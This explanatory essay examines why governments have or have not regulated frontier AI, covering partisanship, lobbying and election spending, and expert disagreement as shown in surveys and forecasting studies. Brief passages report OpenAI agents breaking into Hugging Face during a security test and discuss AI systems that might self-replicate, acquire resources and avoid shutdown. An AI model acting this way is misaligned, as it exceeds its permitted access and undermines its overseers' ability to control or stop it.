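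A party difference also isn't necessarily a difference in values. The survey had no questions about whether government rules would work or what they would cost. A Republican official could care about surveillance as much as a Democrat but oppose a rule because he expects the agency in charge to carry it out badly. That is a belief about government, which evidence could in principle change.

The change between the two years is harder for the values view to explain. The overall rise in support for regulating AI, from 56% to 74%, is too large and too quick to come from a change in officials' basic values. The gap between the parties also halved:

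| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap | 32 points | 16 points |

On the information view, this should happen when officials learn more about a technology. By the second survey, ChatGPT had been out for about six months and public awareness of AI had grown a great deal. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

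Other results from the same surveys weaken the support for the information view. Officials moved toward regulation in general, but their answers about specific effects up to 2050 did not change significantly, and neither did their support for any specific policy. Each official saw only a third of the policy questions, so the surveys could have missed small shifts in policy support. The narrowing of the party gap was also not statistically significant in the researchers' regression. Because each wave questioned different people, the surveys can't show how many individuals changed their minds.

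Officials' own answers gave the information view some support. Across both years, 52% said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they did. Yet by 2023 three-quarters of the sample favored regulation, so many officials must have supported it without feeling adequately informed. If they knew more, they might support it more firmly, or they might find objections they hadn't considered.

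### What makes an AI bill partisan

People can give opinions in a survey without consequence, but state legislators have had to vote on AI laws. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of 129 state legislators with a close study of four AI laws from 2019 to 2022. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and about 2% answered, so the survey may overrepresent people with an interest in AI.

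The legislators agreed across parties on broad questions. Asked to choose between two views, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. Overall, 65% favored starting to regulate now, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on how to regulate. Formal government regulation was favored by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and most of the other Republicans preferred looser oversight.

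Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. This complicates the information view, because the parties disagree about its obvious remedy, which is to give government more experts. Republicans who had promised a smaller government closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which fits the same pattern.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude from the four laws that whether an AI bill becomes a party fight can depend on how its sponsors define the problem, how forceful a tool they choose, who speaks for and against it, and which older policy area it resembles. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican sponsored a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, but opponents disputed that racial bias existed. The sponsor dropped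 that requirement and kept a simpler one, that the public could inspect how the software worked, and the bill passed unanimously.

In 2019 both parties in Illinois supported a law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews. But two years later a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired.

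Two Colorado bills a year apart divided the parties differently. A 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms set insurance associations and chambers of commerce against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, a stricter bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics testified for it, and only two witnesses testified against it. The academics may have helped win Republican votes, but the bill also dealt mainly with government's own use of AI, and few businesses stood to lose from it. Comparing two bills can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

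A wider count of votes shows a similar pattern. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 final votes on state AI bills from 2019 to 2022 and sorts the bills by whether they protected people from misuse of AI. On the protective bills, being a Republican lowered the estimated chance of a yes vote by 16 points, from 99.8% to 84%. On the other bills, most of which aimed at economic growth, party made no clear difference. So most Republicans voted for the protective bills, though final votes tend to overstate support because leaders rarely schedule a vote they expect to lose. Voting on AI also became more partisan over the period, and by 2022 the average AI vote split the parties more than the average vote on other subjects did.

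In the local surveys, officials from the two parties converged on a general statement after 2022, while state legislators divided over particular bills, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement on AI was a "pseudo-consensus". A Democrat might accept a weak rule as a first step, and a Republican might accept the same rule in the hope of avoiding a stronger one.

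None of these state laws dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and all predate ChatGPT. If the pattern held for today's federal bills, incident reporting would attract both parties and shutdown powers would not. But one of the two lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend dangerous development, is a Republican. Party loyalty may matter more as leaders take sides. President Trump's description of the safety fears as a "hoax" is an elite cue, political scientists' term for a signal from a trusted figure about what position to take. Republicans who follow it may vote together even if their values and expectations about AI vary widely.

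### Two meanings of "safe"

People also disagree about which harms AI safety regulation should prevent. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American texts that both have safety as a goal. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, nonbinding guidance that the White House published in 2022, treats a system as safe if it does little harm in ordinary use. It counts discrimination as a harm, and its remedies include independent audits and limits on the data a system uses. California's SB 1047 aimed to stop the most advanced models from causing mass casualties or enormous financial damage.

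A system can meet one standard and fail the other. Hiring software that unfairly rejects women is unsafe under the Blueprint, but SB 1047 would not have covered it. As Wang points out, a model that follows the Blueprint could still cause the kind of disaster SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

Wang traces the difference to whose safety is at stake. People who worry about extinction are thinking of all humanity, while critics ask about particular people whom AI already harms. At a 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain, Kamala Harris, then vice president, asked whether it isn't existential for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs. An official can care about both problems, and a law could cover both, but regulators have limited staff. Which problem they should work on first depends partly on how one weighs a harm happening now against a much larger one that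 may never happen.

Wang calls safety a "boundary object", something that lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on exactly what it means. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the word to cover civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons. This vagueness also makes support for "safety" hard to interpret. In the local surveys, 72% of officials thought the country would benefit from regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". An official worried about biased hiring software and another worried about engineered viruses could both have agreed, so that figure doesn't show how many officials would vote for rules on frontier AI.

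## The case that money, votes and careers decide

Before the 2024 British election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, but eighteen months later its government had not proposed a bill. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, contrasts this with a late-2025 poll of 1,928 British adults, in which 82% supported mandatory safety testing and 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body behind the poll, and wants stricter rules.

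On the interests view, the simplest explanation for the delay is that the companies care far more about these rules than almost any voter does, though ministers may have had good reasons to wait.

### Why a few firms can outweigh many voters

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a hypothetical audit rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. But each company has reason to spend millions on stopping the rule, while few people would spend an afternoon campaigning for $10. People would also get the benefit whether or not they helped to win it, so each person can leave the work to others.

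In 1971 George Stigler, another economist, argued that established firms often want regulation because they can shape it to keep out competitors. Together, the two arguments imply that a company will fight rules that mainly burden itself and support rules that mainly burden its rivals. That makes the interests view hard to refute from public statements, since a critic can attribute either position to self-interest.

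Governments pass laws that industries oppose, often after a disaster draws voters' attention. AI companies would also face organized opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists teachers, lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry among the groups whose incomes AI threatens, and predicts that they too would try to influence a regulator.

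Companies can influence an official by meeting her, by spending money on elections, or by supplying the information she relies on.

### Meetings with ministers

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a coauthor counted the meetings about AI that British ministers disclosed from October 2024 to December 2025. They found at least 530, including 314 at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy. Ministers at DSIT heard 8.7 industry voices for every one from outside industry. Google and its lab DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside industry had 28 combined.

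The authors have a stake in this subject. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some staff of the campaign organization ControlAI founded. ControlAI commented on their draft, and the post argues that ControlAI deserves more funding. The authors disclose these ties and acknowledge that meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

The official records also give little detail about what happened in the meetings. Each entry in DSIT's (2026) records for the last quarter of 2025 gives the minister, the date, the organization and a few words such as "To discuss AI infrastructure". One entry is a meeting with Universal Music Group about AI and copyright. Record companies have generally wanted tighter copyright rules for AI companies, so counting all of industry as one side can be misleading.

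*AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026), an independent count by the anti-corruption group Transparency International UK, also covers Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. It found 42 lobbying engagements on AI in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. Some of that growth must reflect AI becoming more important after ChatGPT. Lobbyists argued for more use of AI or more infrastructure for it in 63% of the 103 Scottish meetings since 2022, and discussed its risks in 9%. Neither count includes ministers' WhatsApp messages or meetings with special advisers, which the rules don't require anyone to disclose.

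This imbalance is normal in British government. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) found that businesses made up 82.6% of those meeting ministers and officials in six departments, while civil society and consumer groups, academics and unions together made up 8.2%. That ratio of about ten to one isn't exactly comparable with the one for AI, because some attendees fell into neither group. Treasury ministers met two banks, HSBC and Barclays, more often than they met all the groups representing consumers, civil society or the public interest combined. Yet Britain regulates banks closely, so unequal access alone can't explain why it has no law on frontier AI.

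Officials may also be thinking about their next job. Spotlight on Corruption counted 38 ministers, senior civil servants and special advisers who moved to companies in the AI sector between July 2024 and September 2026 (UA.News, *UK government held 137 meetings with businesses on data centres*). Former prime minister Rishi Sunak advises Anthropic and Microsoft (Bicer, 2026, *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles*). The committee that vets such appointments barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic, and he said he would give his earnings to charity.

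An official could be lenient with a possible employer long before anyone offers her a job, and no register would record it. But AI companies differ in what they want from governments. Someone hoping to work for Anthropic, which has paid for a campaign for stricter rules, has little reason to oppose such rules.

### When an interest looks like a knowledge gap

Officials who know they lack expertise often have to get advice from people who work for AI companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that these advisers are "not disinterested".

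Suppose a company tells a legislator that auditors can't test its models reliably, and doesn't mention internal results that suggest they can. She votes against an audit rule because she thinks it wouldn't work. A researcher who meets her will conclude, correctly, that she lacks information. But she lacks it because the company benefits from withholding it, and the company can answer the researcher's briefing with one of its own. She would get more lasting help from a rule that made companies report their results, or from technical staff who don't depend on the industry.

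*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most detailed study of how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and is against the public interest.

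The interviewees most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Example | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Arguing that rules would lose a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | Funding university laboratories | 10 |
| Managing information | Withholding details of how a company built a model | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
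| Influence over the media | Sponsored articles and events | 7 |

A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where officials can't match them. The staffer also said that having more technical experts in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely. Companies pay for some of those positions, so the experts may bring the industry's outlook with them. But people who understand the technology may instead see real flaws in the strictest proposals, and we can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right.

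Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Those who worried about capture mostly expected it to produce weak rules or none. The study is limited by its small, non-random sample. The interviewer also showed people a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The interviewees were outsiders describing what companies do, and they mostly lacked access to the companies' own plans.

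Some scholars worry that companies also overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments about AI sent to US federal agencies. They found instead that, in comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

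This is good evidence against one version of the theory, but it doesn't rule out legislators being misled. A company's main advantage is what it knows and hasn't published, which no comment would cite. Companies can also make their best arguments in private. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

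Only four of Wei's interviewees considered donations and gifts an important channel in early 2024. By the 2026 congressional elections, two networks with opposing aims were each spending tens of millions of dollars. Both use super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The fundraising figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

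| | Leading the Future | Public First and Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Major donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

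Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its power, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, reports that most of the candidates the group backed in competitive races lost. Its best-known victory came in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Both sides cared about this race most, and Bores lost it even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

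The money may have had more effect on legislators it was never spent against. A member of Congress who watched Bores lose might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and nobody would know. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers in this way. Opponents also need fewer allies than supporters, because 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill.

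But a candidate can accept donors' help and still take positions they oppose. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. He then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Votes may now count for more than donations. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. According to NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than they fear the industry's money. But much of the public anger was about data centers, and voters who object to one near their homes don't necessarily want audits of frontier models.

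If the new Congress passes safety rules that the old one would not, supporters of the interests view can cite the election as the cause. That will be hard to prove, because a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks that year also gave members new evidence of danger.

### What experts stand to gain

Researchers at AI companies have salaries, and often shares, that depend on their employer's success. Calling a product dangerously powerful can advertise it, and safety rules can raise a rival's costs. One of Wei's interviewees suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to pay for it too. In September 2026 some politicians dismissed the companies' warnings on similar grounds.

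Keeping out small competitors is probably not the main motive. Of the three interviewees who discussed using rules against competitors, one said that AI companies weren't currently seeking such barriers. Another thought the idea made no sense because billion-dollar training runs already keep small firms out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations would also exempt most small developers. But it would cover the largest companies, and a company with a big safety team could comply more cheaply than a rival without one. Such a company could sincerely believe in a rule and also profit from it.

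University researchers have interests as well. Many need computing power that only companies can provide. At a conference on AI ethics, one of Wei's interviewees asked a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Researchers who study catastrophic risk often rely on donors who already worry about it, and might struggle to renew a grant after concluding that the risk was small. Campaigners need donors too, as the post on British ministerial meetings shows.

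Some people have nonetheless spoken up despite what they stood to lose. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said it would not take them.) OpenAI employees, many of whom presumably own shares in the company, also protested against the money that Brockman, its president, was giving Leading the Future to campaign for lighter rules. He then abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million.

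Such cases are hard to explain by money alone. Quitting can bring critics attention and new jobs, but that seems a poor reason to risk most of one's savings. Sincere people can still be wrong, and the skeptics may be just as sincere. LeCun argued against fears of AI catastrophe in 2019, years before he founded his own AI company, though he worked for Facebook at the time.

Money can also shape policy without changing anyone's mind. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying others to change their view. Other interviewees said companies do this with academics by inviting them onto advisory boards or funding them through endowed professorships. These academics still say what they believe, but officials hear more from them than from equally sincere colleagues without a sponsor.

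### Telling an interest from a belief

For the same reason, donations and votes can match closely even if the donations have no effect. Suppose that half of 100 legislators oppose a safety bill. An industry group gives money to 40 of the opponents and 10 of the supporters, and nobody changes position. Then 80% of the legislators who got money vote against the bill, compared with 20% of the rest. That difference of 60 percentage points could be mistaken for the effect of the money. A better study would record each legislator's position before the donation and compare any later change with changes among similar legislators who received none.

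The most useful cases are those where someone's stake changes while the evidence stays the same. A legislator who has announced her retirement no longer needs donors or votes. If retiring members become more willing to support AI rules than party colleagues who are running again, electoral interests had probably discouraged their support. The comparison is imperfect because a retiring member may be looking for a job in the industry.

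A researcher could ask experts at AI companies to estimate the danger anonymously, then compare their answers with what they say under their own names. Internal documents can show whether a company's private and public statements match, as they later did for some chemical and fossil fuel firms. A company's support for a specific rule is also informative when the rule would cost it more than it would cost its rivals.

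Even when someone's stake in regulation clearly changes, it can be hard to tell whether self-interest explains their position. Cédric O was a senior French official known for criticizing the technology industry. After cofounding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Two of Wei's interviewees independently raised his case, which looks like an example of self-interest. He could reply that running an AI company taught him what the rules would cost. Knowing whether he also favored exempting Mistral's competitors would help in judging that reply.

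## The case that experts disagree among themselves

On the divided-experts view, a legislator who ignores Geoffrey Hinton's advice on AI may be following Yann LeCun's. The two shared a Turing Award, and she has no training that would help her judge which of them is right. She may be well informed and uninfluenced by donors, but she has heard respected researchers make opposite predictions, so she either follows the ones she finds more convincing or waits until they agree.

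Disagreement among experts can explain why careful officials hesitate to regulate AI. An official who has read only an open letter about extinction may think that scientists agree about the risk. If she also reads the replies, she will learn that they don't, and may become less willing to vote for new rules.

But disagreement among experts isn't in itself a reason to do nothing. In the earlier worked example, an audit rule was worth having if the chance of catastrophe was above 2.5%. Hinton's guess is about 50% and LeCun's is 0%. An official who gives Hinton a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise accepts LeCun's figure, should put the risk at 5% and support the rule. She might reasonably distrust this method, because it gives the most influence to whoever names the highest number. It also matters what the experts disagree about, since she might have heard them disagree about whether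 audits work.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues studied nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast's guests include AI researchers and technology executives, who often talk for two or three hours.

Language models did most of the analysis. They first summarized what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. DeepSeek and Claude then separately broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. They labeled each premise as one of the five kinds described earlier and added unstated premises that the argument needed. GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced a final one. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral).

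The models then paired every optimistic conclusion on existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different person, which made 9,182 pairs. Most of these pairs were between people who had never debated each other. For each pair, the models checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. In the 82% of pairs where one person couldn't, they looked for the premises that clashed. Finally, they separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the two speakers settled a root disagreement.

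LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed on seven points, but only three were underlying disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable.

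The raw shares of each kind of disagreement can mislead, because guests state many more facts than forecasts. If clashes occurred at random, more of them would be about facts. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each share with a baseline, which is how common that kind of premise was in the two arguments:

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements on existential risk | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
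| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the remaining 4% or so. Forecasts caused more than twice as many root disagreements as the baseline predicts, and present facts caused about half as many as it predicts. Disagreements about values were also rarer than expected. If officials are following people like these guests, research on how AI systems behave could narrow the political dispute too.

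These results call for caution because the guests are not officials, and some, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, are not AI researchers. Their stated reasons may differ from their real ones. Guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, which could reflect what they know or what they stand to gain. The models classified 42.5% of the guests' value premises as unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise, so the results on values depend heavily on the models' guesses.

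Human reviewers checked only the step in which the models extracted arguments from the summaries. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation. In the later step of identifying clashes, DeepSeek and Claude both found the same clash as GPT-4.1 in about 74% of cases on existential risk.

The biggest limitation is that these conclusions were about risk, and people can agree about a risk without agreeing about regulation. Two people who both oppose extinction have little reason to argue about values when they discuss whether AI could cause it, but they might well do so when they discuss how much economic growth to give up to prevent it. Koçak and colleagues also compared Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but Dalio wanted governments to treat this as an emergency. Two of the four root disagreements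 between Altman and Dalio were about values, including whether a change that helps people on average calls for urgent policy. This is one pair, and values made up only 6.7% of root disagreements about jobs overall. Still, a debate about audits or bans would contain more conclusions like Dalio's about what governments should do.

### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, a long discussion might bring them closer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that tested this. Specialists debated threats to humanity for four months with "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

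Perhaps four months on many different threats left too little time for AI. Some of the same researchers ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024). For eight weeks, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

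Their estimates barely converged. The median worried participant initially put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and ended at 20%. The median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They had become more hopeful about governments without necessarily accepting the skeptics' arguments.

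The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The researchers illustrate a fairly informative question with a skeptic whose estimate starts at 1%. One answer would raise it to about 3.4% and the other would lower it to 0.4%, so she would remain much less worried than the other group either way.

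Most of the gap came from longer-term expectations. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon after that AI would far exceed humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450. The groups gave similar chances of AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, with the worried at 40% and the skeptics at 30%.

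The two groups also started from different assumptions. The skeptics tended to expect the world to change slowly, while the worried group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said real demonstrations of dangerous AI would make them more concerned. OpenAI's agents may have provided such a demonstration when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026, though LeCun's response shows that people can disagree about what a demonstration means.

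Nine of the project's 11 skeptics were superforecasters and only two were specialists in the field, although the project is often cited as evidence that experts are divided. The skeptics were more like an official who has studied AI diligently than like a specialist such as LeCun. Their experience counts against the view that missing information explains the disagreement, since 80 hours of good information barely changed their minds. The group was small, though, and the worried participants were found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, so they can't represent all worried experts.

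Disagreement about the probability may also matter less for policy than it seems. One skeptic wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. The median skeptic's estimate of 0.12% is well below the 2.5% threshold in the worked example, but a cheaper rule or a larger estimate of the loss would lower that threshold.

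### What surveys of experts find

Small panels of volunteers can't show how common each opinion is. The best-known attempt to measure this is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered one question about the chance of AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave much higher numbers.

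People with opposite views can cite this survey. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, and notes that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A skeptic could point out that 62% gave a lower chance. The 38% figure rose to as much as 51% in other versions of the question.

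Wording affects forecasts of AI progress even more, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. An official who hears only one of these dates could misjudge how urgent researchers think the problem is.

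*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts. They rated 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, and could read one another's reasons and change their answers. The experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the risks if governments and companies added no new protections. The figure for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. With practical protections, five risks stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks as well as inequality and environmental harm.

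These numbers seem much more alarming than the 2023 ones, partly because "catastrophe" here included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded. An expert could expect such a loss and still dismiss the risk of extinction. The published figures are also averages, which can hide disagreement. An average near 21.5% could mean that everyone said about 20%, or that a third of the experts said 60% and the others said 2%.

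Survey results also depend on who answers. Before the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% to 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. Some of that gap probably came from who chose to attend. An official who judges expert opinion by such events will overestimate how worried the field is, and one who judges it by industry conferences may underestimate it.

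These estimates don't show which rules experts want. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on regulation, from a 2024 survey of American AI experts. More of the experts worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, while 21% were unsure. Only 15% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, so most of those who worried about too little regulation can't have been pessimistic about AI in general. If officials followed majority opinion among experts, they would lean toward more regulation. But the question covered AI regulation of any kind, and the experts may have had privacy or bias in mind.

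Among the same experts, 53% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. Distrust of companies was more common among experts at universities (60%) than among those in private business (39%). An expert who favors regulation but doubts the government's ability to carry it out may still advise an official against a particular bill.

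Experts who want rules may also undermine one another. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, describe a feud between people who fear future catastrophe and people who work on present harms, such as surveillance and poor conditions for data workers. Some who work on present harms call talk of catastrophe a distraction, while many who fear catastrophe treat present harms as trivial by comparison. An official who listens to both groups may conclude that the experts can't agree, although both want regulation. Arnold and Toner think both could support outside audits, a public system for tracking incidents, clearer legal liability and more technical staff in government.

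Researchers have agreed on some priorities for what scientists should study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had Bengio, Stuart Russell and 12 others on its steering committee, and researchers from universities and AI companies contributed. But its drafters revised it to contain points of broad agreement, and the same people may still disagree about what governments should require.

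### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, have given officials one of the most developed arguments against strict controls. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies gradually. They argue that AI methods can improve quickly, but businesses and public services take much longer to adopt them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners first had to reorganize production.

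Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI through familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system can access. They think many defenses against misuse belong outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter may still catch the fraud. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because that would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' security. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

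*An International Agreement* argues for the reverse. It says the race to superintelligence must be halted to avoid extinction, and calls for coordination among all relevant companies and governments. Supporters of early binding rules can add that governments need years to negotiate such an agreement.

Experts disagree partly about whether AI has to spread through the economy before it can cause serious harm. Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems in products, but it offers less protection against a system that escapes from its developer during testing, before any customer has it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a security test, so the break-in didn't depend on businesses adopting them. A defender of the normal-technology position could argue, as LeCun has, that the break-in was preventable.

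The other crux is how much damage an unnecessary rule would do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures against superintelligence would make the world less safe if AI turns out to be normal. In the worked example, the audit rule did 5 units of damage. If a stricter rule removed the same share of the risk but did 50 units of damage, because it also concentrated power, the threshold for supporting it would be 25% instead of 2.5%. An official who put the risk at 10% would support the audit rule but oppose the stricter one.

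### How much evidence does a rule need?

Officials have to decide before these questions have clear answers. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts led by Bengio, described this problem in 2025 as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm. The report mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can agree in advance on protections that take effect when certain warning signs appear, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

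In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should reflect scientific understanding rather than hype. They want governments to speed up the production of evidence rather than simply wait for it, for example by encouraging tests before release, making companies more open about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

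Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry that demands for evidence can become an excuse for delay. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries once used similar demands to put off regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because researchers can more easily document harms that are simple to measure or have happened before, and because companies can choose what to disclose. They propose starting with rules that help people find and study risks, and list 15 goals for them, including incident reporting, outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

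The two articles make many of the same recommendations. Narayanan is a coauthor of the *Science* article, and he and Kapoor also support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. So disagreement among experts may help explain why Congress hasn't banned superintelligence, but it doesn't explain well why Congress hasn't passed a broad reporting law, which experts in several camps would welcome. A large survey of experts about specific bills would test this better than a few articles can.

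Part of the remaining dispute is factual. Suppose a government needs three years to pass and enforce a rule. It has time to wait for clear evidence of danger if that evidence would appear ten years before a catastrophe, but not if it would appear only one year before. Researchers can measure how long past laws took. They can also study how quickly AI systems go from showing the first signs of a dangerous ability to having it in full, though the next ability may develop at a different pace.

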